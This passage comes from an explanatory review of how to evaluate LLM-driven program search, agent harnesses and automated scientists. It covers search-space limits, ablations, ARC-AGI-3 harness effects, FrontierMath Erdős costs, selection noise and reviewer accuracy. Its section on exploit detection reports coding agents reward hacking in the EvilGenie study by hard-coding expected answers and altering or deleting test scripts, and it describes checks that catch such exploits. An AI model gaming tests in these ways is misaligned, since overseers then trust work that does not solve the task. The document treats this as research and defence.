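$$\min_{f\in S'}A(f)^2\ \le\ \min_{f\in S}A(f)^2 .$$

A search confined to $S$ cannot get below the minimum on the right, however good the model or the loop is. Only changing the search space can lower that limit.

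A larger search space helps only if the search can still handle it. The researchers suspected that using more than eight coefficients would lower the bound further, but numerical errors stopped them. They also chose this problem and its reformulation themselves, so the factor of twenty does not apply to mathematics in general. The experiment explains why different pipelines can report the same record, since they may all have reached the limit that people set when they wrote the evaluator.

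### Other ways people shape the result

People also choose what kind of program the model has to write. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) studies the problem of packing equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Usually the model writes a whole program that outputs a packing. Here it writes three smaller functions, which create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement and disturb an arrangement at random. A fixed procedure, written by people, alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps a new arrangement only if it is better. This is a version of basin-hopping, an optimisation method from the 1990s.

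With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, the usual setup packed 11 hexagons into a larger hexagon with sides of 3.9296, and the new setup needed sides of only 3.9245. AlphaEvolve's result was 3.9301. The change also made the program more general. The best program from the usual setup produced overlaps when run on 12 hexagons, while the new program set records for 12, 15 and 16 without further evolution.

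Kravatskiy and colleagues also cite a result that involves no language model. Berthold and colleagues wrote the hexagon problem as a set of equations and inequalities and gave it to general-purpose optimisation software, which reached 3.9249 for 11 hexagons and beat AlphaEvolve for both 11 and 12. Conventional software is a baseline worth including for problems that can be written this way, because comparing language-model methods only with each other would not show whether any of them was needed.

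Credit becomes harder to assign when people edit the final program. Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved a program that reached 0.9512 on the second autocorrelation inequality. An expert then modified it so that it could start from AlphaEvolve's best solution, which scored 0.96102, and the modified program reached a record 0.96258. That record depends on the new program, the person who adapted it and an earlier search by a different system.

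Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect to reformulation. For circle packing, ShinkaEvolve's default prompt gives the best known total, suggests circles of different sizes with larger ones towards the centre, and recommends a way to calculate the radii. That last hint simplifies the problem a good deal. Once the centres are fixed, let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between centres $i$ and $j$, and $u_i$ the distance from centre $i$ to the nearest side of the square. The remaining task is to maximise

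$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le r_i\le u_i,\qquad r_i+r_j\le d_{ij}\ \text{ for } i\ne j .$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. The search then has to choose only the 52 coordinates of the centres instead of 78 numbers.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that its pipeline beat AlphaEvolve's packing after fewer than 150 programs and presents this as a sign of efficiency. Gideoni and colleagues reran the pipeline three times with the default prompt, which includes hints, and three times with a minimal prompt that leaves them out. It reached its published total in all three runs with the default prompt and in one of the three with the minimal prompt. If the prompt made no difference and exactly four of the six runs were bound to succeed, all three default-prompt runs would be among the successes one time in five by chance. The test is therefore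 suggestive at best, but it casts doubt on comparisons between systems that use different prompts.

A strong starting program can guide a search in the same way as a hint. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten records on Packomania, a public list of the best known packings, at a cost of $28. Its loop is a single script that makes one model call per iteration, without islands or an evolutionary database. But the loop started from a numerical optimiser that already used linear programming to calculate the best radii. The low cost is good evidence that a loop can be simple, but much weaker evidence of what the model could have done from scratch.

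It is not always clear where the set-up ends and the search begins. *CodeEvolve* evolves part of its prompt, so the final prompt comes partly from the search loop. People still wrote the first prompt, which for circle packing already contained the full mathematical conditions.

### Evidence that the loop and the model matter

Google DeepMind's own ablations of AlphaEvolve suggest the opposite of what Gideoni and colleagues found. The ablations covered two tasks, searching for matrix multiplication methods and solving the kissing number problem. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size.

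In the version without evolution, the model received the same initial program every time. Another version omitted the problem-specific context from the prompt. On the matrix task, the developers also tried using only the small language model, restricting evolution to part of the file, and not evolving the prompt's instructions. Each change lowered the results. The paper plots a combined score for all targets against the share of the computing budget used. The curves therefore show which versions did better, but a gap between two curves does not correspond to a particular number of multiplications or spheres.

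Both sets of experiments include the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while the three $20 methods reached 402 to 438. Evolution alone cannot explain this gap, because ShinkaEvolve also evolves programs and had the lowest score of the four. Differences in money, context and models are all possible reasons. Another is that, on many problems, AlphaEvolve gives each new program the best object found so far. By contrast, the prompt that Gideoni and colleagues used for circle packing asks for a program that starts from nothing and finishes within five minutes.

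The FunSearch paper also tested individual components, alternative language models and a baseline without a language model. Unlike AlphaEvolve, FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, plausibly because the model only had to write one short function, which a small model can do about as well as a large one. If so, the model's contribution depends on how much of the program people leave for it to write.

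*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded searches by 15 language models on 8 tasks. Models that solved problems better in a single attempt tended to get better results from the search, though single-attempt ability didn't fully explain the differences. This correlation can't separate skill at editing from general ability, but it suggests that a search loop seldom makes up entirely for a weak model.

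*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested selection directly in a loop like AlphaEvolve's and found that choosing good example programs mattered more than showing the model their scores. The standard version showed the model the highest-scoring earlier programs with their scores. One variant chose the best programs but hid the scores. Another showed the scores but picked programs at random from the history, and its performance collapsed.

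This seems to contradict the success of conditioned sampling, which also picks programs at random. The likely difference is where the programs come from. Conditioned sampling draws only on the previous generation, and *DeltaEvolve* drew on the whole history. Suppose that new programs are on average better than the ones in the prompt by an amount $\delta$. If the prompt always uses the latest generation, the tenth generation is $9\delta$ better than the first. If it uses all earlier generations equally, the average for generation $t+1$ is

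$$m_{t+1}=\frac{m_1+\cdots+m_t}{t}+\delta ,$$

and the tenth generation is only about $2.8\delta$ better. Old programs keep pulling the average down. Discarding old generations can therefore do part of the work of selection, provided that the model usually improves on what it sees.

Other components have turned out to be unnecessary. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result of each change and fill in a worksheet comparing the prediction with what happened. An ablation comparing the agent with a minimal loop found that this structure did not account for its results. The paper still says the worksheet leads to more coherent results.

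Keeping or reusing good programs helps, especially on hard problems that need many steps, but there is much weaker support for elaborate ways of managing those programs. The experiments disagree less than they first seem to, because the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues mostly test the elaborate management, while the "no evolution" version of AlphaEvolve removes reuse altogether.

### One problem across several studies

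Many groups have used the 26-circle problem, but comparing their scores directly can mislead. Independent sampling reached 2.632 in one study, and OpenEvolve reached only 2.54142 in another. Results from further runs, including one listed in *Squeeze Evolve* (2026), show why this difference is not good evidence that evolution makes results worse.

| Method | Models | Budget | Best total | Reported by |
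|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.632 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Conditioned sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.63590 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | 300 generations | 2.541 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.2 | 40 million tokens | 2.41852 | Ishibashi and colleagues |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.2-codex | 40 million tokens | 2.54142 | Ishibashi and colleagues |
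| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | 2.634292 | *Squeeze Evolve* |

OpenEvolve's scores range from 2.41852 to 2.634292, and the oldest models in the table produced the best one. That score would put OpenEvolve ahead of independent sampling instead of far behind it. Differences in prompts, starting programs and settings probably explain much of the spread, but the studies changed several of these at once, so their effects can't be separated.

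Two separate groups using OpenEvolve with models from the GPT-5.2 family ended at 2.541, the value for the grid packing. Any run with similar settings may get stuck there, whichever model it uses, or these models may tend to propose the grid and then fail to move away from it. Running OpenEvolve with the same prompt and starting program on both the older and the newer models would distinguish these explanations.

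During its search on the 26-circle problem, *Squeeze Evolve* never ran the programs it produced. It used the confidence of its language models, two open ones from OpenAI, to decide what to build on. It scored a sample of 128 candidates only at the end and reported the best, which the paper calls comparable to the results of the best evolutionary systems. If a loop can do this well without scores to guide it, the problem may have become too easy to show what a good evaluator or archive contributes.

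### Why there are no unique shares

Even a perfectly controlled experiment may not give each component a definite share of the credit. Four circle-packing scores from Ishibashi and colleagues' comparison of OpenEvolve with Vesper show why. The Vesper scores are from runs without the exploit detector or the database.

| Model | OpenEvolve | Vesper |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 2.48092 | 2.63586 |
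| gpt-5.2-codex | 2.54142 | 2.63599 |

Moving from the weaker model in OpenEvolve to the stronger model in Vesper raises the score by 0.15507. If the model changes first, it contributes 0.06050, or 39% of the improvement. If the harness changes first, the model contributes 0.00013, or less than 0.1%. Both calculations are correct, so the model's share depends on which change is counted first. Each score is the better of two runs, so the exact percentages mean little, but more runs would not remove the dependence on order, because Vesper brings both models close to the best known packing and leaves the stronger one almost no room to improve.

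Averaging over the two orders would give the model about 20%. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain. It is a reasonable convention when people have to agree on a number, but it is not a property of the system, because adding a third component or choosing a different weak model would change it.

The loop's contribution also depends on the model in the five-step example from earlier, so it has no single value even in a case simple enough to calculate exactly. Doubling the chance of getting each step right from 5% to 10% cuts the average number of attempts from 100 to 50 with the loop, and from 3.2 million to 100,000 with independent sampling. The loop therefore reduces the average number of attempts by a factor of 32,000 with the weaker model and 2,000 with the stronger one.

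Sometimes the components do not interact. On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran reached 0.3521 with the old formulation and 0.3482 with the new one. The formulation therefore accounts for all of the improvement, regardless of the order in which the changes are made. This conclusion applies only to what the researchers varied. None of the methods would have produced a bound without both a working evaluator and a model able to write the optimiser.

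An ablation measures a loss within one pipeline, and the losses from separate ablations need not add up to 100%. If a discovery needs both a capable model and an archive, removing either one loses the whole result, so the two losses add up to 200%. Ablations can also exaggerate a component's value, because the developers tuned the remaining parts to work with it.

Comparing a complicated pipeline with a baseline that uses the same model, prompt and evaluator shows whether the pipeline is worth using on those tasks at that budget. The result may change with a larger budget or a different model. Changing only the model shows how much the pipeline gains from a better one, and changing the problem formulation shows how much the original search space limited every method. Comparing published scores from different studies can show only that each set-up is able to reach its reported score.

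To find out how the model, the search loop and the problem formulation interact, researchers have to test them in different combinations. Two models, two loops and two formulations make eight combinations. Ten runs of each combination at $20 a run would cost $1,600 for one problem, or $14,400 for nine.

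## How should a capability that only the whole system has be measured?

A model that works through a pipeline has no single score on a task. The result depends on the harness, the evaluator, the problem formulation and the budget as well as the model, and it can differ between runs even when all of these stay the same. Anyone who reports a system-level capability has to specify all of these and show how much the results vary.

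### Score as a function of budget

Let $P$ be a fixed combination of model, harness, evaluator and problem formulation. A run with budget $b$ returns one final candidate, $x_b$. If $V$ is the candidate's score on a separate test, the pipeline's capability at that budget is the average over many runs,

$$C_P(b)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(x_b)\bigr].$$

The test $V$ should differ from the evaluator inside the loop, because the loop has already selected candidates for doing well on that evaluator.

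A single score gives one point on the curve $C_P(b)$. Two methods' curves can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at a larger one. Unlike a single score, the curves show separately how much better one method does for the same money (the vertical gap) and how much less it spends for the same result (the horizontal gap). If independent sampling reaches the loop's score after spending five times as much, the loop has saved money on something the simpler method could also do.

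The budget should include failed attempts, the computing used for scoring, and, as Gideoni and colleagues point out, whatever the developers spent on tuning the search. The comparison also depends on whether the budget is set in money or time. In their $20 comparison on mathematical bounds, the baselines finished each problem in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten, so a comparison at equal running time would have favoured the baselines more.

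### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the scoring at the launch in March 2026. If the human reference player needed $h$ actions on a level and a system needs $a$, the system scores $(h/a)^2$, capped at 1. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. Reasoning between actions does not count towards $a$.

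*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports two sets of results for the new OpenAI model on private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary.

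| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

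Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where there was almost no room left for improvement. How much more reasoning helps therefore depends on the harness, much as how much a stronger model helped depended on whether it ran in OpenEvolve or Vesper.

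A budget curve requires a score recorded at each of several spending caps, so these rows do not form one, although each has a cost. More reasoning often made the run cheaper, probably because better plans needed fewer moves and requests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and joins one model's reasoning levels with a line. Astra's line would mostly move toward lower cost as reasoning increased. The score of 35.2% with no reasoning is twice the score at low effort, which is hard to explain and is a reason not to read much into any one row.

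ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to test how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the harness kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had been discarding that reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

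Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7% are both valid for the systems that produced them. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which treats every model alike but still suits some better than others, so it does not measure the model alone. It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses, as TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't be used with Astra's scores because it comes from the public games.

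It also matters how general a harness is. The features in the Provider Adapter are available to any developer and contain nothing about the games. By contrast, The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill on the familiar game must have come from the harness. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing which games its builders had seen.

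With the Provider Adapter, the test can no longer distinguish between stronger systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter in December. Its predecessor had scored 99.9%, so the result cannot show how much better the new model is.

### One attempt or many

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A system solves one by writing a proof or disproof in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

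Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that this cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and that only the benchmark run's result, 2 of 68, counts as a score.

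The rise from two to five reflects both larger budgets and repeated attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom give the cost of every success, so we can estimate the two effects separately. The table counts the attempts that had succeeded by each spending level. The last column sums the success rates, which gives the expected number of solutions from one attempt at each conjecture.

| Spending per attempt | Problem 74 | Problem 126 | Problem 1 | Problem 548 | Problem 571 | Expected solutions |
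|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2.0 |
| $450 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2.6 |
| $700 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2.9 |
| $1,400 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3.2 |

By this estimate, a single pass with far more money per attempt would solve about three conjectures. The other two successes came from repeated attempts. The score of two at $300 also looks fairly stable, since every attempt on problems 74 and 126 succeeded within that budget.

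The table gives only a rough budget curve. The agent's set-up varied, and some failed attempts stopped before reaching the larger amounts, so the lower rows may understate performance. Reading one long attempt at several spending levels also assumes that the system would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. Epoch's agent could check its remaining budget, so it may plan differently with $100 left than with $1,000.

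An error in the benchmark run shows how much this can matter. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. The researchers recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. They could not correct the error's effect on the model's pacing, because its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining when it had spent $300. At the actual prices, the run must have cost about $37,000. Epoch's figure of $20,000 is what the run would have cost if the limit had worked.

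The cost of a solution also depends on whether it includes failed attempts. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. Dividing the full $20,000 between the two solutions gives about $10,000 each, more than forty times as much. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports OpenAI's estimate that the tokens in its successful solutions would cost roughly $2,000, which also leaves out failed attempts. Someone planning to use the system on an open problem needs a figure that includes them, because nobody knows beforehand which attempts will work.

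By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The solvers did not work under a common budget or harness, so the total is not a later point on Astra's curve. The published proofs do affect future scores, because new models may learn them in training. Epoch's remedy is to exclude conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

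### Why the winner of a noisy search looks too good

Even with a fixed budget, a search can choose a candidate because it scored well by chance. Gideoni and colleagues found this when they searched for better agent scaffolds, which are programs that arrange several model calls to solve a task. A simple scaffold might send a model the same question five times and return the most common answer.

The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds. The questions came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions per exam in their data. Each search evaluated its scaffolds three times on the 2024 questions, which gave 90 graded answers per scaffold. The 2025 questions were the test. The scaffolds could make at most ten model calls per question.

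The scaffolds that the searches chose scored over 10% lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, and a handwritten majority vote did best on the test. Harder questions in 2025 could explain part of the drop. But the same scaffolds also scored lower on the 2024 questions when they were evaluated ten times, which difficulty cannot explain. Independent sampling also looked better than ShinkaEvolve at first, but the two were almost exactly even with ten evaluations.

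A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a search produces 50 scaffolds, each of which answers 40% of questions correctly, and scores each on 100 questions. The standard deviation of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner looks about 11 points too good. The search would report an accuracy of 51% when it had found no improvement at all. With 500 scaffolds, the winner would look about 15 points too good.

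The noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 50 scaffolds were truly 45% accurate and the others 40%, it would score highest only about 13% of the time.

This example treats every question as equally uncertain, but real exams include questions that a scaffold almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, which add little noise. For a majority vote over five answers, Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each 2025 question would need over 60 evaluations to bring the standard deviation down to half a point. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of evaluations, so with three evaluations it would be about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high. Other scaffolds may be noisier than a majority vote, but this estimate suggests that selection caused only part of the drop between the two exams.

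### Reducing the noise

Evaluating every candidate many times would take a lot of compute, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade of tests like AlphaEvolve's. In the example with 50 scaffolds, the search could take the five best and score each on 1,000 new questions. This doubles the total from 5,000 graded answers to 10,000, whereas scoring all 50 on 1,000 questions would take 50,000. If all the scaffolds are equally good, the winner's score would then overstate its accuracy by about 1.8 points on average, down from 11.

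A cascade cannot recover a scaffold that the first stage has discarded. The scaffold with 45% accuracy would reach the top five only about 39% of the time, so its chance of winning overall would rise from 13% to just under 39%. That is a large gain, but the search would still usually miss this scaffold. A larger first test or more places in the second stage would help. In the AIME experiment, independent sampling with a cascade found a better scaffold, which performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers but did not beat it.

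For the final result, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 effective questions and a 95% confidence interval. Their count includes repetitions, so ten passes over 30 questions are enough. However, ten passes over one exam measure performance on those 30 questions precisely but reveal little about how the scaffold would do on another exam. Even with 300 independent answers, the interval at 40% accuracy is about 5.5 points on either side, which is too wide to separate scaffolds that differ by three points. The interval also has to come from new data, because one calculated from the scores used to pick the winner will be centred too high.

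To compare two methods, the researchers recommend the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of method A beats a run of method B. With scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ from separate runs, one can estimate it by comparing every pair,

$$\hat P(A>B)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S(a_i,b_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if $a_i$ is higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means the methods are even. ShinkaEvolve's probability of improvement over independent sampling in the scaffold experiment was 0.49. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so a method that always wins by a trivial amount gets a perfect 1. An average difference should accompany it.

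A search method's scores have to come from repeated whole searches. Evaluating one final program a thousand times measures that program very well, but it cannot show whether the search was lucky to find it. Suppose two equally good methods are compared by matching every search from one against every search from the other. With three searches per method, one of them would win all nine comparisons 10% of the time. With 20 searches each, the share of comparisons won by a given method would fall between 0.32 and 0.68 about 95% of the time.

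None of this helps if the evaluator measures the wrong thing, because a candidate that exploits a flaw will do so on every repetition. Catching the flaw requires a second evaluator that the search has never used. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, well ahead of about 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it only tied with Claude Fable 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games. One possible reason is that its training covered this type of puzzle. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the ARC Prize competition, where one winning entrant found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the official ranking. ARC Prize (2026) also reports that the entry's top-scoring run had all its extra machinery turned off.

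### Three ways to detect an exploit

A second evaluator can be a set of hidden tests, a language model that reads the code, or a check for changes to protected files. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared all three on 154 difficult programming problems. A coding agent worked in a folder containing the problem, its solution, a testing script and most of the test cases, and could edit every file. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all commercial agents, and people reviewed the solutions that the automatic checks flagged.

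Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks, such as programs with the expected answers written into the code. Three used shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed the hidden tests as well, because the hidden cases were no more varied than the visible ones. In at least two other cases, Claude Code wrote some of the expected answers into the code and still failed the visible tests, so checking only successful programs for exploits would have missed them.

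The check for edited files mostly caught harmless behaviour. Gemini deleted the testing script five or six times (the paper's counts differ), but only after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In one other case it changed the script, and the reviewers counted this as reward hacking even though the program was correct. The check cannot detect answers written into the solution itself, but it is still useful because it takes almost no effort and reveals attempts that hidden tests would miss.

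Language models were the best detectors. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two older models made no errors. These results rest on only 12 confirmed positives among the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and not every unflagged solution was reviewed. Gabor and colleagues warn that short competition programs are probably easier to judge than large projects.

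The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of those nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. A high exploit rate can therefore be partly due to a bad evaluator, so pipelines must be run on the same tests for their rates to be comparable.

A detector's usefulness depends on how common exploits are among the programs it inspects. Across all problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of sound solutions and missed 2 of 12 bad ones. If those rates held in a search loop where 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, GPT-5 would catch about 8 of the 10 exploits among 10,000 candidates and raise about 100 false alarms, so over 90% of its flags would be wrong. In the 120 PRISM runs described earlier, 22 of the winning programs were exploits. If GPT-5 inspected only the winners, it would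 catch about 18 of the 22 and raise about one false alarm. Selection concentrates exploits among the winners, so an expensive check is most useful there.

The loop selects for exploits that its own detector misses, so at least one check should stay outside the loop. A model that judges code should also receive it without comments, because ACES produced false labels.

For some tasks the evaluator can be strict enough that a second one adds little. FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator, a proof checker built to withstand deliberate cheating. Only the text of the proof leaves the agent's container. Comparator checks that the theorem is identical to a trusted copy, rejects unapproved assumptions and rechecks the whole proof from the beginning. The main remaining risk is that the trusted copy misstates the original conjecture, which a person has to check.

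### A test plan for one pipeline

Suppose a team wants to know whether its evolutionary pipeline adds capability on transaction scheduling, where the goal is to finish all the transactions quickly. This is a good test task because new workloads are easy to generate and some of its exploits are already known.

The search uses five workloads. Every condition uses the same problem statement, starting program and evaluator, and the four conditions with a language model all use the same one.

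| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | The system under test |
| Full pipeline with parents picked at random | Shows what selection by score contributes |
| Conditioned sampling | Shows whether feeding back recent programs is enough |
| Independent sampling | Shows what the model achieves without feedback |
| Conventional optimisation software | Shows whether the task needs a language model |

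Each condition with a language model gets 20 runs of $20, for a total of $1,600. The team records the best program at $5, $10 and $20, and one run can supply all three results if the pipeline does not tell the model its budget. Repeating the full pipeline and independent sampling with a second model costs $800 and shows whether the loop's advantage depends on the model. Ten runs of the full pipeline at $80 each cost another $800. Independent sampling needs no extra runs at $80, because the team can combine programs from the $20 runs. The conventional software gets the same computing time for evaluation as the other methods, and any money spent on tuning a method counts towards its budget.

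At the end of each run, the team tests the ten highest-scoring distinct programs on a second set of 30 workloads. It then tests the best of them on a final set of 100, which it uses only once. Someone who has not seen the first evaluator writes the final evaluator, which checks that every transaction appears exactly once and calculates the finishing time independently. A language model and a person read each winning program before the team looks at the comparison between methods.

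The harness saves every prompt, candidate, parent, score, error and cost, along with the exact version of every file, in a place that the model cannot change. For unexpected behaviour, it should also record:

- edits outside the permitted code, including changes to time limits;
- new processes, network requests and unusual use of storage;
- scores better than a known mathematical limit;
- claims in the model's text that no recorded tool call supports;
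- the first appearance of each exploit and all its descendants.

The last item lets the team distinguish an exploit that the model invented many times from one that spread by inheritance. The team also reads a random sample of unflagged candidates, including some that failed, and reports how many runs contained an exploit and how many ended with one. If none of the 20 runs contains an exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

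Before the first run, the team writes down what will count as a lead. A lead might require a probability of improvement above 0.68 and an average reduction in finishing time of at least 2%.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The full pipeline leads every other condition at $20 and still leads independent sampling at $80 | The loop adds capability on this task at these budgets |
| It leads independent sampling but ties with conditioned sampling | Feeding back programs helps, and the rest of the machinery adds nothing measurable |
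| It ties with the version that picks parents at random | Selection by score adds nothing measurable |
| It leads at $5, but independent sampling has caught up by $80 | The loop saves money on results that the simpler method can also reach |
| It leads on the search workloads but not on the final ones | The loop has fitted its programs to the search workloads or found an exploit |
| All methods stop at about the same score | The problem formulation may be setting the limit, and the team should try another |

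Only the first result would show that the whole loop achieves something that none of the simpler methods can for the same money, and it would show this for only one task. Repeating the plan on five tasks would cost about $16,000 in model use, less than ARC Prize spent on a single row of its Standard harness results for Astra.

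## How well can an automated scientist's research be judged?

No program can check whether a research question was worth asking, whether an experiment answers it, or whether the answer is new. Developers of automated scientists therefore use language models as judges, and people who evaluate these systems rely on model reviewers, conference reviewers or experts in the field.

The AI Scientist uses models as judges both during its experiments and afterwards. In the template-free version, GPT-4o picks which working experiments to develop further, based on their metrics, training behaviour and plots. The Automated Reviewer grades the finished papers, and those grades are most of the developers' evidence about the papers' quality.

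### How accurate is the Automated Reviewer?

The version in the 2026 *Nature* paper runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It reads a paper's PDF and follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Lu and colleagues tested it on human-written papers from ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They treated the conference's decision as the correct answer. Because o4-mini's training data may have included older decisions, they tested it separately on papers from 2025.

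The human comparison comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a reviewer accepts the papers it should accept and how often it rejects the papers it should reject. Random guessing gives about 50%.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
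|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts papers that the conference accepted | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| Accepts papers that the conference rejected | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |

When Sakana AI announced the *Nature* paper, it claimed that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". That is true of balanced accuracy, but the two make opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Wrongly accepting a paper is the worse error when the goal is to find out whether a generated paper is good. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer's plain accuracy was 65%, no better than rejecting every paper would have achieved.

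The developers also report that the Automated Reviewer beat the human committee on the F1 score, which combines the share of good papers a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. F1 tends to rise when a larger share of the sample is good. The published rates imply that ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample, compared with about 29% in the NeurIPS data. A human committee with the same error rates would have scored about 0.57 on the 2025 sample, rather than the reported 0.49. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.67, so the difference between the samples accounts for nearly half of its lead.

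### What an acceptance is worth

How much an acceptance means depends on how many good papers there are to begin with. Suppose that an automated scientist writes 1,000 papers and 50 of them, or 5%, deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 of the 50 good papers and 494 of the other 950. The share of its acceptances that are correct would be

$$\frac{0.05\times0.83}{0.05\times0.83+0.95\times0.52}\approx 0.08 .$$

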